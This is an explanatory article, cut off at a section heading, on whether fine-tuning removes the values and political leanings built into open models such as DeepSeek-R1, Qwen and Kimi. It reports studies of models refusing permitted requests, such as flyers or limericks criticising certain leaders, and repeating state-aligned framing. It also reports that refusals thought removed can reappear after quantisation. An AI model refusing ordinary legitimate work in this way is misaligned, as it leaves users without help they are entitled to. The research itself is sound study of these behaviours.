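# Can fine-tuning remove the values built into an open foundation model?

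## What are a model's values, and what does fine-tuning change?

Many companies and governments build their AI systems by retraining a model that another organisation has published. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company founded in 2023, did this to make Sakana Namazu, a large language model (a system that produces text) for Japanese businesses. OpenRouter's *Sakana Namazu* (2026), a page on a marketplace for AI models, gives its release date as 11 August 2026. Sakana AI started from Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese firm Moonshot AI had put online for anyone to download, and trained it further on in-house data. It aimed to improve the model's Japanese and its knowledge of Japanese business practice, reduce unnecessary refusals on certain topics, and limit bias in the answers. The company also wrote a test, FairPoliticsQA, of whether answers lean toward the values of any one country. Kimi K2.6 scored 34.10%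 on it and Namazu 56.30%. That is a large gain, though on the company's own test, and nobody can tell from the score alone how much of the remaining gap comes from Moonshot's training.

Building on another developer's model is common. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), reports that descendants of Chinese models made up 63% of the new retrained models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in September 2025. Singapore's national AI programme built its flagship model on Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The US legal AI firm Harvey built its first in-house model on Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to Global Times' *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*. Developers abroad also use American models. Sakana's earlier Namazu family had one version built on a Chinese model and two built on models from Meta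 and OpenAI, according to Lautier's *Le Japon lance Sakana Chat, son propre concurrent à ChatGPT*.

The resources needed to train a model explain much of this. Sakana announced on 26 October 2026 that it had begun training its own models from scratch, with the smaller one due in spring 2027. 王 (2026) points out in *靠中国模型起家，日本AI独角兽谋划上市？* that this takes far more computing power, data, staff and money than adapting a finished model.

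### From raw text to a published model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with the user's text. The Kimi K2 models have about a trillion weights. The program calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model's abilities and tendencies are spread across the weights, and no separate file lists its facts or opinions. Developers change these abilities and tendencies mostly by training, which means adjusting the weights in many small steps.

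Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model and adjusts the weights to make each actual next token more probable, minimising the sum of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole collection. The resulting *pretrained model* has most of the knowledge it will ever have, but it continues text rather than answering questions, and may respond to a question with a list of further questions. Its outputs also tend to reflect the dominant opinions in its training text, even where no one intended this, as Cyberey and Evans (2025) note in *Steering the CensorShip*.

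Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. The developer supplies examples of good answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, or a scoring rule. These shape the model's tone, how much detail it gives, and which requests it declines.

In the last stage, release, the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights under a licence that lets others run and modify them. Developers often release code and a technical report with the weights, as they did for the four Chinese model families that Meinhardt and colleagues profile, but they seldom release the training data. Downstream developers therefore usually receive a trained model without a full record of what went into it.

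The term "base model" has two meanings. Sakana calls Kimi K2.6 its base model, meaning the model it started from, although Moonshot had already post-trained it. The term can also mean a model that has only been pretrained, like the "Base" variant of Kimi K2, which Moonshot offers alongside a post-trained "Instruct" variant. The difference affects what a later developer inherits. Shisa V2 405B, a Japanese model, started from the Instruct version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, according to Willison's *Shisa V2 405B*, so its makers inherited the results of both Meta's pretraining and its post-training. RakutenAI-7B, also Japanese, started from the pretrained version of a model by the French company Mistral, according to NVIDIA, so its makers had no assistant behaviour from Mistral to undo. From here on, *original model* means whatever model a later developer starts from, *pretrained model* means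 one without post-training, and *derivative model* means the product of the retraining.

### Ways to retrain a model

Fine-tuning on example answers is the simplest method. The developer collects questions with answers written by people or another AI system, then trains the model to imitate those answers. The model learns by predicting the next token, as in its earlier training, but the developer usually scores only its predictions of the answer's tokens.

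Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, with a mark showing which is better. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own trial answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods commonly include a brake, and in its usual form the goal is to maximise

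average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how much that movement costs. Developers include the brake to protect fluency and skill. It does not distinguish between skills and leanings, however, so it also tends to preserve any habit of the original model that the reward does not touch.

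Continued pretraining returns a model to plain text prediction, on a new body of text. The Saudi company Humain used it for humain-m3, an Arabic model with 428 billion weights that descends from MiniMax-M3, a Chinese model. Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* reports that the new text contains more than one trillion tokens. Middle East AI News reports that safety training and fine-tuning come afterwards, and that Humain plans to publish the weights once both are complete. Unusually, Humain commissioned the model and MiniMax itself delivered it, so a model's original developer may still be involved when it is adapted for a foreign customer.

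A low-rank adapter is a way of storing the change, and a developer can combine it with any of these methods. The weights of a model sit in large tables, or matrices. Instead of altering a matrix *W*, the developer freezes it and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows. Together they hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many, which makes retraining possible on much cheaper hardware. Anyone who keeps the adapter as a separate file can also delete it and recover the original model exactly.

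| Method | Rough amount of data | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | A thousand to a million or so answers | Potentially every weight, most of them slightly |
| Preference training | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of pairs | Potentially every weight, most of them slightly |
| Reinforcement learning | Thousands to tens of thousands of questions, with many trial answers to each | Potentially every weight, most of them slightly |
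| Continued pretraining | Billions of tokens to more than a trillion | Usually every weight, and by more |
| Low-rank adapter | Depends on the method it accompanies | No original weights; adds new ones, often about 1% of the total or fewer |

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, although the figures are rough and practice varies widely. Ten thousand example answers of 500 tokens each come to five million tokens. A pretraining run of 15 trillion tokens, a typical size for a recent large model, is three million times larger. Fine-tuning can still have a large effect, because a small change to the weights can change behaviour a lot.

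### Four kinds of value-laden behaviour

A model's values are its stable tendencies to favour some answers, framings and priorities over others across many situations. This definition covers only behaviour, so it does not require that the model believes, wants or cares about anything. Because one odd answer does not show a stable tendency, an observer can check for values by asking the model many questions, in varied wordings and languages, and seeing whether its answers consistently favour the same things.

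The definition also applies whether a tendency is good or bad. Cyberey and Evans observe that safety training and censorship share the technical aim of stopping a model from producing what its trainer does not want, and that which word people use depends on their values. The same kind of training can make a model refuse to explain how to make a weapon or refuse to discuss a massacre.

People often use "values" or "bias" to mean any of four different things. A user's asking a model whether Taiwan is part of China can show how they differ. The government in Beijing claims the island as Chinese territory. Taiwan has its own elected government, army and currency, and about a dozen states have formal diplomatic relations with it.

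The model may refuse, for instance by replying that it cannot discuss the subject. Refusals are the easiest of the four to count, which is one reason so much of the evidence concerns them. They can still be hard to classify, because some models open with an apology or a disclaimer and then answer anyway. Cyberey and Evans therefore score the start of each response from 1 for full refusal to −1 for full compliance, with 0 for a mixture.

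If the model answers, it has to frame the answer by choosing facts, terms and emphasis. It may repeat Beijing's formula that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China, which makes the answer *state-aligned*. An answer can also be framed using only true statements. One answer might mention only that a 1971 United Nations resolution gave China's seat to the government in Beijing. Another might add that the resolution does not mention Taiwan and that the island elects its own president. Calling Taiwan simply "a country" is also a framing, which the United States government avoids in its official position.

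People disagree about the standard for judging a framing. Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, a Japanese model, with support from a government programme (Rakuten, 2026). According to 世界新聞網's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼 中網民酸：又贏麻了*, a Chinese-language news report, users asked it about islands that Japan administers and China also claims. Its answer gave Japan's position and also mentioned China's claim. Some users suspected the model had a Chinese origin, then found the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 named in its configuration file. They were right about the origin, but an answer that reports both claims would be neutral by many standards.

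Third, the model may lack the relevant knowledge. If the original developer filtered the pretraining text, the model may have seen little about, say, Taiwan's first direct presidential election in 1996. Missing knowledge and withheld knowledge can look alike. One way to tell them apart is to ask about the fact indirectly, for example by requesting a list of East Asian elections in the 1990s. If the election appears, the model had the information. If the fact really is missing, training the model to be more forthcoming will not supply it and may lead the model to invent something, so the developer has to train it on text that contains the fact.

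Finally, the answer may follow from a general priority. A model might consistently place the territorial integrity of states above the wishes of a region's inhabitants, or the reverse, which a tester could check by also asking about Catalonia, Kosovo and Scotland. Retraining the model only on questions about Taiwan could correct every answer about Taiwan but leave that priority in place. The same holds for an American model that habitually puts individual choice before family obligation, which many American users would not notice.

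Each kind of behaviour needs its own test. Lautier reports that the original model behind Sakana's earlier DeepSeek version refused 72% of sensitive political questions, and that the retrained version refused almost none. The refusal rate doesn't measure what the answers say. In describing its newer model, Sakana treats two of the four kinds of behaviour as one. It calls FairPoliticsQA a measure of neutrality, then takes the higher score as a sign that the model makes better use of Japan-specific knowledge and context. A model could improve on either without improving on the other.

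### Weights and app filters

Developers can also restrict a model while it runs, without changing its weights. Cyberey and Evans list the usual methods: standing instructions that the operator places before the user's question, sample answers that show the desired behaviour, and a second model that checks questions and answers for unwanted content. These methods are easier to change than training, but they add cost and delay.

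These filters are part of the developer's own app or online service. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them on their own computers gets whatever the developer trained in, but not the filters. Chinese rules on model output can affect both the training and the filters. A journalist who tests a chatbot on the company's website is testing the weights and the filters together, so the result may overstate what a downstream developer would inherit.

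A downstream developer can also change a model's answers without changing its weights, by adding an instruction such as "present all sides of territorial disputes". Customers who use a derivative model only through an online service see the combined effect of its weights, instructions and any filters, and cannot easily separate them. To find out what fine-tuning did, a tester needs the original and the derivative weights, and has to run both under the same instructions with no filter on either.

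### Three meanings of "remove"

Developers who say they have removed a bias usually mean that the behaviour no longer appears in tests. That may be enough for a company that runs a customer-service assistant under its own control, but how much the result shows depends on what the tests cover. A model that answers openly about Taiwan in English may still refuse in Chinese, or return to the old framing partway through a long task that no one tested.

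In a stricter sense, a behaviour has been removed only if it cannot easily be brought back. This can be tested by comparing the effort needed to restore it with the effort needed to teach it to a similar model that never had it. Suppose that fifty example answers restore the old refusals in a derivative model, while a similar model that never had them needs five thousand to learn them. In that case, the earlier retraining suppressed the refusals but left most of what produces them intact. This standard matters to a government that publishes a national model, because others will retrain that model again for their own purposes.

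The strictest meaning of removal is that the internal structure that produced the behaviour is gone. Testing a model's answers cannot establish this, because the model can contain a structure that no test question activates. Researchers have to examine the model's weights and its internal calculations as it runs, and they have no agreed method for proving that a structure is absent. Namazu's published scores are relevant only to the first meaning, and even in that sense a result of 56.30% is a reduction rather than complete removal.

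## How do a developer's values get into an open model?

A model's values can come from text that its developer collected or filtered out, text that other models wrote, and the examples and scores used in post-training. Developers choose some of these influences and take on others unknowingly. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes between biases that a model picks up from society through its data and restrictions that a government requires companies to impose. Both can lead to the same answer, so a model's praise for the Chinese government does not by itself show whether anyone trained the model to give it.

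### Text from the web

Most pretraining text comes from crawls of the public web, so a model learns from what people in each country can publish. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) gives the example of two Chinese-language encyclopedias that developers often use as training text. The Chinese company Baidu runs Baidu Baike under heavy state censorship. The Chinese edition of Wikipedia is uncensored, but China blocks it, so few people there can read or edit it. A developer in California who collects Chinese text therefore collects text shaped by these restrictions, without intending to promote anyone's views.

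The most thorough evidence on this comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*. Commercial developers do not disclose their training text, so the researchers examined CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models that includes 189.5 million Chinese documents. They split each Chinese document into five-word sequences and compared it with news articles that the authorities had scripted and with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app. Their measure, cosine similarity, is 0 when two documents share no five-word sequence and 1 when they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. They counted 0.2 or higher as a match. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. Among those that mention the party's plenums, the meetings of its Central Committee,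 24% matched.

According to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the study's companion website, 1.64% is about 41 times the share of CulturaX that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. The ratio probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers counted state material on any website but counted Wikipedia only under its own web address. Many developers also add Wikipedia to their training text separately. The concentration by topic is more informative, because a model learns about party plenums mainly from documents that discuss them, and about a quarter of those documents overlap with state text.

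Companies could have removed this material from their training data. To check, the researchers gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media and measured how often the models completed them correctly. The models did so 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as for phrases from ordinary Chinese web text. They had therefore probably seen the material in training, although the test cannot measure how much it influenced them.

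State media's share of web data can be much higher in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that it is as high as 17.8% in Uyghur. A developer training a model in such a language has little other text to use.

### Testing the effect of state media

Waight and colleagues tested whether state media in training text changes a model's answers, using Llama 2 13B, an older open-weight model from Meta. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, they chose it because it had seen little or no Chinese state media. They continued pretraining separate copies of the model, each on one kind of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news, or general web text from CulturaX. They then asked questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and politics, and compared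 each copy's answers with those of a Llama 2 model without the extra pretraining. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the copy gave the more favourable answer nearly 80% of the time, compared with about half the time if the extra text had no effect.

Before extra training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was an autocratic country. Afterwards it denied this and described China's socialist system as a form of democracy. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, also on the companion website, shows that all three kinds of text made answers more favourable to the government. Scripted news had the largest effect and general web text the smallest. Some of the shift therefore came from training on Chinese web text of any kind.

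The figure of nearly 80% is how often an answer was more favourable, and the difference within a pair may have been small. The researchers also warn in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that recently added text tends to influence a model more. In an ordinary pretraining run, the same articles would be scattered among billions of other documents. The experiment shows that state media can shift a model's answers, but it does not measure how far state media has shifted any commercial model's answers.

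The extra training in Chinese also affected answers in other languages, most of all those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese. This matters to a company like Sakana AI because Chinese training text may make a model's Japanese answers lean toward Beijing, and a developer who checks only the Japanese training text will miss the cause.

The researchers could not repeat the experiment on commercial models, so they asked those models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. If Chinese state media had influenced the models, their Chinese answers should be more favourable. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each had come from. They rated the Chinese answer as more favourable in 75.3% of the pairs about China and in close to half of the pairs on other subjects. AI models also served as judges, with GPT-4o rating the GPT models' answers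 and Claude Opus rating the Claude models' answers. In those ratings, the share ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet's answers to 88.2% for Claude Opus's. The human ratings are the more independent check, because each AI judge rated models from its own developer.

These models were old by the time the paper appeared, and the same researchers have since repeated the comparison. *Model Audit* covers nine newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers asked each model 828 questions in both languages and had a panel of six models judge the answers. All nine gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. The researchers left out every question that a model refused in either language, so the result covers the content of answers and not refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each refused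 more than a fifth of the questions.

The original paper also covers 37 countries in which one language dominates. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its government, compared with their answers in English. This fits the explanation but is only a correlation. Many countries with little press freedom also have languages with little text online, and models tend to answer less reliably in those languages. The evidence from China is stronger because there is plenty of Chinese text online. The researchers found no sign that any government had published its propaganda to influence AI models, though they expect governments to try.

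### Filters and synthetic text

Developers discard most of the text they collect, mainly to remove spam, duplicates and badly written pages. Many use a small model that scores text by how closely it resembles writing they consider good. Gururangan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt such a filter for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* and ran it on American school newspapers. It tended to give higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. A filter meant only to remove bad prose can therefore tilt a model toward one group's way of writing about the world.

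Other filters have a political purpose. The developers of TildeOpen, an open model for European languages, filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) notes that Russia runs large propaganda operations in dozens of languages, and that Latvia's media regulator has identified and blocked domains linked to Russian state-controlled media. The developers also filtered Russian-language text by topic. For example, Russian law effectively criminalises public expression that departs from the state's position on LGBT rights, so Russian web text on the subject mostly repeats that position.

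The reasoning behind the filter is sound, but the filter is still a choice of values. Its drawback is that a model trained on little Russian state media will learn less about how the Russian government argues its case.

Developers also have models write or rewrite training text. Moonshot, for instance, had a model rephrase part of Kimi K2's pretraining text in different styles. Rewriting can change a text's emphasis. If the rewriting model comes from another company, that company's choices may enter the new model even though the two models share no weights. Developers usually don't choose the leanings that come with synthetic text.

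### Post-training

Post-training gives a developer the most direct control over a model's values. The developer's staff write guidelines for a good answer, and people or AI systems apply them when they write example answers or choose the better of two answers. Some of these guidelines openly state values that the developer deliberately chose. For example, Anthropic trained early versions of its model Claude on a written "constitution" that drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

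Post-training can also produce leanings that nobody chose. The people who rate answers bring their own tastes and politics to the work, and general rules can have unforeseen effects. For example, a model trained to avoid putting people in danger may refuse to write a satirical poem about a king whose country imprisons his critics, even for a user who lives thousands of kilometres away.

### What Chinese law requires

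Developers in China also have to follow rules on content. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. They also prohibit output that incites people to overthrow the state, undermines national unity or harms the country's image. A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a safety assessment.

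In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee set numerical thresholds for these duties in a technical document, the Basic Safety Requirements. Before collecting text from a source, a developer must check a sample of it, and must not use the source if more than 5% of the content is unlawful or "unhealthy". The document lists 31 risks to test for, beginning with violations of the core socialist values. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The developer must also prepare one list of questions the model should refuse and another of questions it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on the first list and no more than 5% of those on the second.

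The second list has to include questions about China's political system, history and national image, so a developer cannot pass by training a model to refuse everything sensitive. The model has to answer questions on many political subjects in ways the authorities accept. The rules therefore encourage state-aligned answers as well as refusals, and a downstream developer who removes only the refusals may find that the model gives state-aligned answers instead.

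A national standard that keeps the same general approach, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It is formally only recommended, but providers have good reason to follow it because it describes how to carry out the safety assessment they need.

The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to that public. As worded, they do not cover a company in Tokyo that runs Chinese weights for Japanese customers, and they do not clearly cover publishing weights for use abroad. They can still affect those weights indirectly, because a developer that sells a service in China and publishes the same model abroad has little reason to train a second version without the restrictions. The 2024 document also told developers to treat the safety of output as a main criterion during training, which alters the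 weights. It told Chinese companies that build on another company's model to use one registered with the authorities, so an open model that meets the rules is more useful to them.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) provides evidence that the leaning is in the weights. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded by Meta through a trust. In March 2026 it tested ten models from six companies, including two open models from DeepSeek. It ran the DeepSeek models through Google's cloud service, mostly on servers in the United States, with the extra content filters switched off. It asked for yes-or-no opinions, such as whether a leader had done a good job. When DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an opinion on China's leaders and institutions, it was favourable in all 60 cases. DeepSeek-R1's opinions were favourable in 84% of 56 cases. Filters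 in DeepSeek's own app cannot explain these answers, but the test does not show whether they come from post-training to meet the Chinese rules, from the pretraining text, or from both.

The United States has no comparable rules for AI services offered to the public. A July 2025 executive order calls for ideological neutrality, but only in language models that federal agencies buy.

### Values in American models

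Researchers first looked for national values in Western models by giving them questions from opinion surveys. Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, gave an Anthropic model questions from surveys conducted in many countries. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that the answers of five OpenAI models resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. These models are now old, and few users ask an assistant to fill in a survey, but the studies show that a model whose developer is not subject to a censorship law can still reflect views common in particular countries.

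The Oversight Board's test is closer to ordinary use. The Board asked each model for opinions, and also for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick aimed at a leader or institution. Of the ten places in the test, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States do not. The Board sent all requests in English from an internet address in Australia, where such criticism is legal.

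On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between AI models, places and targets, the odds of refusal were about 8.6 times higher for the restrictive places. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1, so the models were clearly more likely to refuse requests about the restrictive places, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

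Llama 4 Maverick matters most for downstream developers, because its weights are open and Meta is American. It refused none of the requests about permissive places and 30% of those about restrictive ones. It wrote every flyer the Board requested against Donald Trump, King Charles and Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, but refused all five against each of Xi Jinping and the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. Whenever it gave an opinion on supporting a restrictive government, it advised against doing so, nearly always citing human rights. Yet it often advised against protesting in those countries too. A company that builds on Llama 4 may therefore inherit both a preference for liberal democracy and a reluctance to help people criticise certain autocrats.

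The Oversight Board could not determine what caused the pattern. Web text alone probably cannot explain it, because models from the same company differed sharply. Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for flyers and limericks, while Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of those about restrictive places. xAI's Grok 4 Fast also refused none. The Board suggests that training data creates weak associations and that post-training explains the more consistent behaviour.

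Caution about users' safety may be part of the reason. When models advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. However, a model's explanation of its own answer is unreliable evidence, as the Board stresses. Local law doesn't explain every refusal either. Taiwan does not punish such criticism, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and only 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. The Board's figures for Taiwan are also uncertain, because its table gives Gemini 3 Flash a refusal rate of 25% there, but its text gives zero.

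### Why the country of origin is a poor guide

Models from the same country can differ a good deal. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl and colleagues asked models from several regions to describe prominent political figures and checked how favourable each description was. The models differed by region, but those from different American companies also differed from each other, mainly over progressive values. The Chinese models differed depending on whether they were aimed at users at home or abroad.

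In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) directly compared the effects of a model's country of origin and the language of the request. They took 60 political issues from American and Chinese news, half about each country, and asked two American and two Chinese models to write letters, reports, stories and other texts about them. Each model received 36,000 requests, half in English and half in Chinese. A fifth model classified the stance of every text. The table shows the results for the issues about China, combining "mostly" and "only" favourable texts into one category and "mostly" and "only" critical texts into another. The remaining texts were neutral or refusals.

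| Model | In English: favourable | In English: critical | In Chinese: favourable | In Chinese: critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 11.2% | 33.4% | 31.3% | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.3 (US) | 11.9% | 39.7% | 22.0% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 16.1% | 34.1% | 38.0% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-3 (China) | 12.8% | 27.1% | 39.0% | 10.8% |

In English, DeepSeek-V3 criticised China about as often as GPT-4o-mini did, and more often than Qwen-3. In Chinese, GPT-4o-mini was closer to DeepSeek-V3 than to Llama-3.3, which is also American. On average, the language of the request affected the stance slightly more than the model's country of origin did.

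These averages hide large differences on particular issues. The Chinese models wrote more favourably or neutrally about Beijing's treatment of the Uyghurs and its control over Tibet, and the American models wrote more critically. Lim and Röttger also found that origin usually mattered more than language on issues about the United States. When writing in Chinese, both Chinese models were critical in about 30% of their texts on those issues, compared with 8% for GPT-4o-mini and 16% for Llama-3.3. Knowing a model's origin therefore helps testers choose subjects, though it does not predict the results. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found a similar pattern in five Chinese chatbots. They were most likely to repeat false claims about Taiwan's elections and domestic affairs, and more likely to debunk viral hoaxes on other subjects.

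Comparing a model's Chinese answers with its English ones can also mislead. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed only a small gap between the two languages in the newer audit by Waight and colleagues, because it already gave strongly favourable answers about China in English. To deal with this, the researchers compared models with each other in the same language, using a method from the ranking of chess players that they describe in *Cross-Model Audit*. The method gives every combination of model and language a strength *s*, chosen to fit the judges' decisions, such that

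probability that *i* is judged more favourable than *j* = *sᵢ* / (*sᵢ* + *sⱼ*)

DeepSeek V4 Pro was the model most favourable to China in both languages. Its odds of being chosen as more favourable were about 40 times those of the average model, so the judges would be expected to choose its answer over an average model's about 98% of the time. Someone who tested only the difference between languages would have taken it for one of the less biased models.

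## How well have attempts to retrain Chinese models worked?

Since 2024, companies and individuals outside China have retrained Chinese models to change how they answer political questions. The makers report large effects, and in several cases they say censored or state-aligned answers fell almost to zero. Outside testers, who have mostly asked each model a few questions, have found more of the original framing than you would expect from the makers' figures.

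### Early attempts

One of the first reports is from June 2024, when Willison (2024) shared Leonard Lin's informal tests of Alibaba's Qwen 2 and some models retrained from it. Qwen 2 refused over 80% less often in Chinese than in English on the same questions. The Chinese answers were not necessarily more open, because their tone ranged from lecturing to nationalist propaganda. The retrained models were versions of Dolphin, a family of models trained to refuse less, and they seemed to have lost most or all of the censorship.

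In January 2025 the Californian company Bespoke Labs released Bespoke-Stratos-32B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B that it had trained on about 17,000 worked solutions written by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Most of the solutions were to problems in mathematics, programming and science. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, ran the model on its own computer and asked it about Taiwan in Chinese and English. The answers in both languages recommended an open mind and respect for differing views, then stated that Taiwan is an integral part of Chinese territory.

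The China Media Project presents this as a sign that official framing can persist in models that Western companies claim to have rehabilitated. But Bespoke Labs was trying to improve the model's reasoning, and its training examples had little to do with politics. The case therefore shows only that the framing can survive retraining that wasn't meant to remove it.

The word "bias" has caused similar confusion. Also in January 2025, the Israeli company Hirundo (2025) announced that it had cut bias by up to 76% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small Meta model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Its chief executive described the result as a balance of "performance and fairness". Bias in that sense usually means stereotypes about groups of people, so the 76% figure is not evidence about Chinese political content.

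### R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1

The first large attempt aimed at Chinese censorship was R1 1776, which the San Francisco search company Perplexity AI released in February 2025. It is a version of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights that works through a problem in writing before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the procedure. Human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity built a classifier that could recognise those topics in several languages and used it to select 40,000 prompts, leaving out any with personal information. It then produced a factual answer to each prompt in R1's usual style, including the written reasoning, and fine-tuned R1 on the prompts and answers.

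Perplexity tested its retrained model, R1 1776, on 1,000 prompts about frequently censored topics. Human and AI judges rated how evasive each answer was and whether it was censored outright. The original R1 censored about 85% of its answers, and R1 1776 censored none. On the same test, the rate was about 73% for DeepSeek-V3, 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 0% for GPT-4o. If the prompts were a random sample of questions on these topics, finding no censored answers in 1,000 would put R1 1776's true rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but that limit would not apply to other kinds of questions.

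The China Media Project tested Perplexity's free version of R1 1776 and got a less favourable result. In English, its answers on most contentious subjects were more nuanced than the original model's. In Chinese, its answers had hardly changed. One answer was that Taiwan "has been an inalienable part of China since ancient times". Its answer about human rights abuses in Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, praised the government's work and attributed the accusations to foreign forces with political motives.

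Both results can be true. Perplexity's judges looked for evasion and censorship, and an answer that openly repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan doesn't refuse or evade the question. Perplexity's overall figure could also hide a difference between languages, depending on how many of the test prompts were in Chinese. The China Media Project quotes a few answers, which show that R1 1776 could still produce strongly state-aligned answers but not how often it did so. It also used an online service, where the operator's instructions can affect the answers. Some refusals returned after others quantised a version of the model, storing its weights at lower numerical precision, so the training may have only hidden those refusals rather than removed them.

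Microsoft released its own retrained version of R1, MAI-DS-R1, in April 2025. According to the model card (the description published with it), Microsoft trained it on about 350,000 examples in many languages on subjects where R1 had shown bias, plus 110,000 examples from a public dataset that teach a model to decline harmful requests. Together, that is more than eleven times as many examples as Perplexity used. Microsoft tested the model on about 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on topics R1 had blocked. It reported that MAI-DS-R1 responded to 99.3% of them, about the same as R1 1776.

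Because it covers several languages, this test is broader than one in English alone. But the 99.3% is a response rate, so like Perplexity's figure, it doesn't measure what the answers say. Microsoft separately scored how well answers addressed the question. That is closer to measuring content, although a relevant answer can still be one-sided.

### Small projects with less data

By 2026 individuals and small groups were retraining much smaller Chinese models with little data. One way to need less data is to train only on questions that the original model answers badly. For *ReAligned Qwen3.5 2B*, the developers wrote prompts on a wide range of sensitive topics, which they divided into hard, soft and situational censorship. They put the prompts to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and scored its answers with their own classifier. Then they discarded every prompt that had produced an acceptable answer and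 trained on the rest.

Building the training set only from faults that a classifier detects avoids retraining behaviour that needs no correction, but the result depends heavily on the classifier. If it detects refusals and slogans but misses a selective choice of facts, the retrained model will keep choosing facts selectively. Scoring the finished model with the same classifier would not reveal the problem.

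The developer nbeerbower used even less data to train Bubba, an adapter for Qwen3.6-27B. According to *Bubba Qwen3.6 27B LoRA 3ep*, the training set contains only 492 pairs of answers, half of them in English. The method, ORPO, is a form of preference training that teaches the model to imitate the better answer and makes the worse one less likely in the same step. If the answers average 500 tokens, the whole set is about half a million tokens.

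The test was also small. In *Bubba Qwen3.6 27B LoRA*, nbeerbower explains that the model answered each of 29 items five times, and that the scoring method checked the text for particular markers. No test prompt appeared in the training data. The closest match was a differently worded question on the same topic, which shared about two-thirds of its tokens with a training prompt. Keeping test prompts out of the training data matters because a model could otherwise score well by repeating memorised answers.

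Most of Bubba's scores reached their maximum after one pass through the data, but one kept rising with each further pass. The developer attributes this to Chinese-language data carrying the official framing. With only 29 items, the evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the China Media Project's experience with R1 1776, which had changed much more in English than in Chinese.

The developer also compared training to a control vector, a fixed adjustment to the model's internal calculations while it runs. The control vector scored slightly higher on neutrality (3.80 against 3.60) but lower on what the developer calls corroboration (17.60 against 18.00). With only 29 items, these differences are too small to show that either method is better. The adapter has a practical advantage, however, because its effect is included in the weights, so users do not have to set anything up.

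### Hirundo's retrained Qwen

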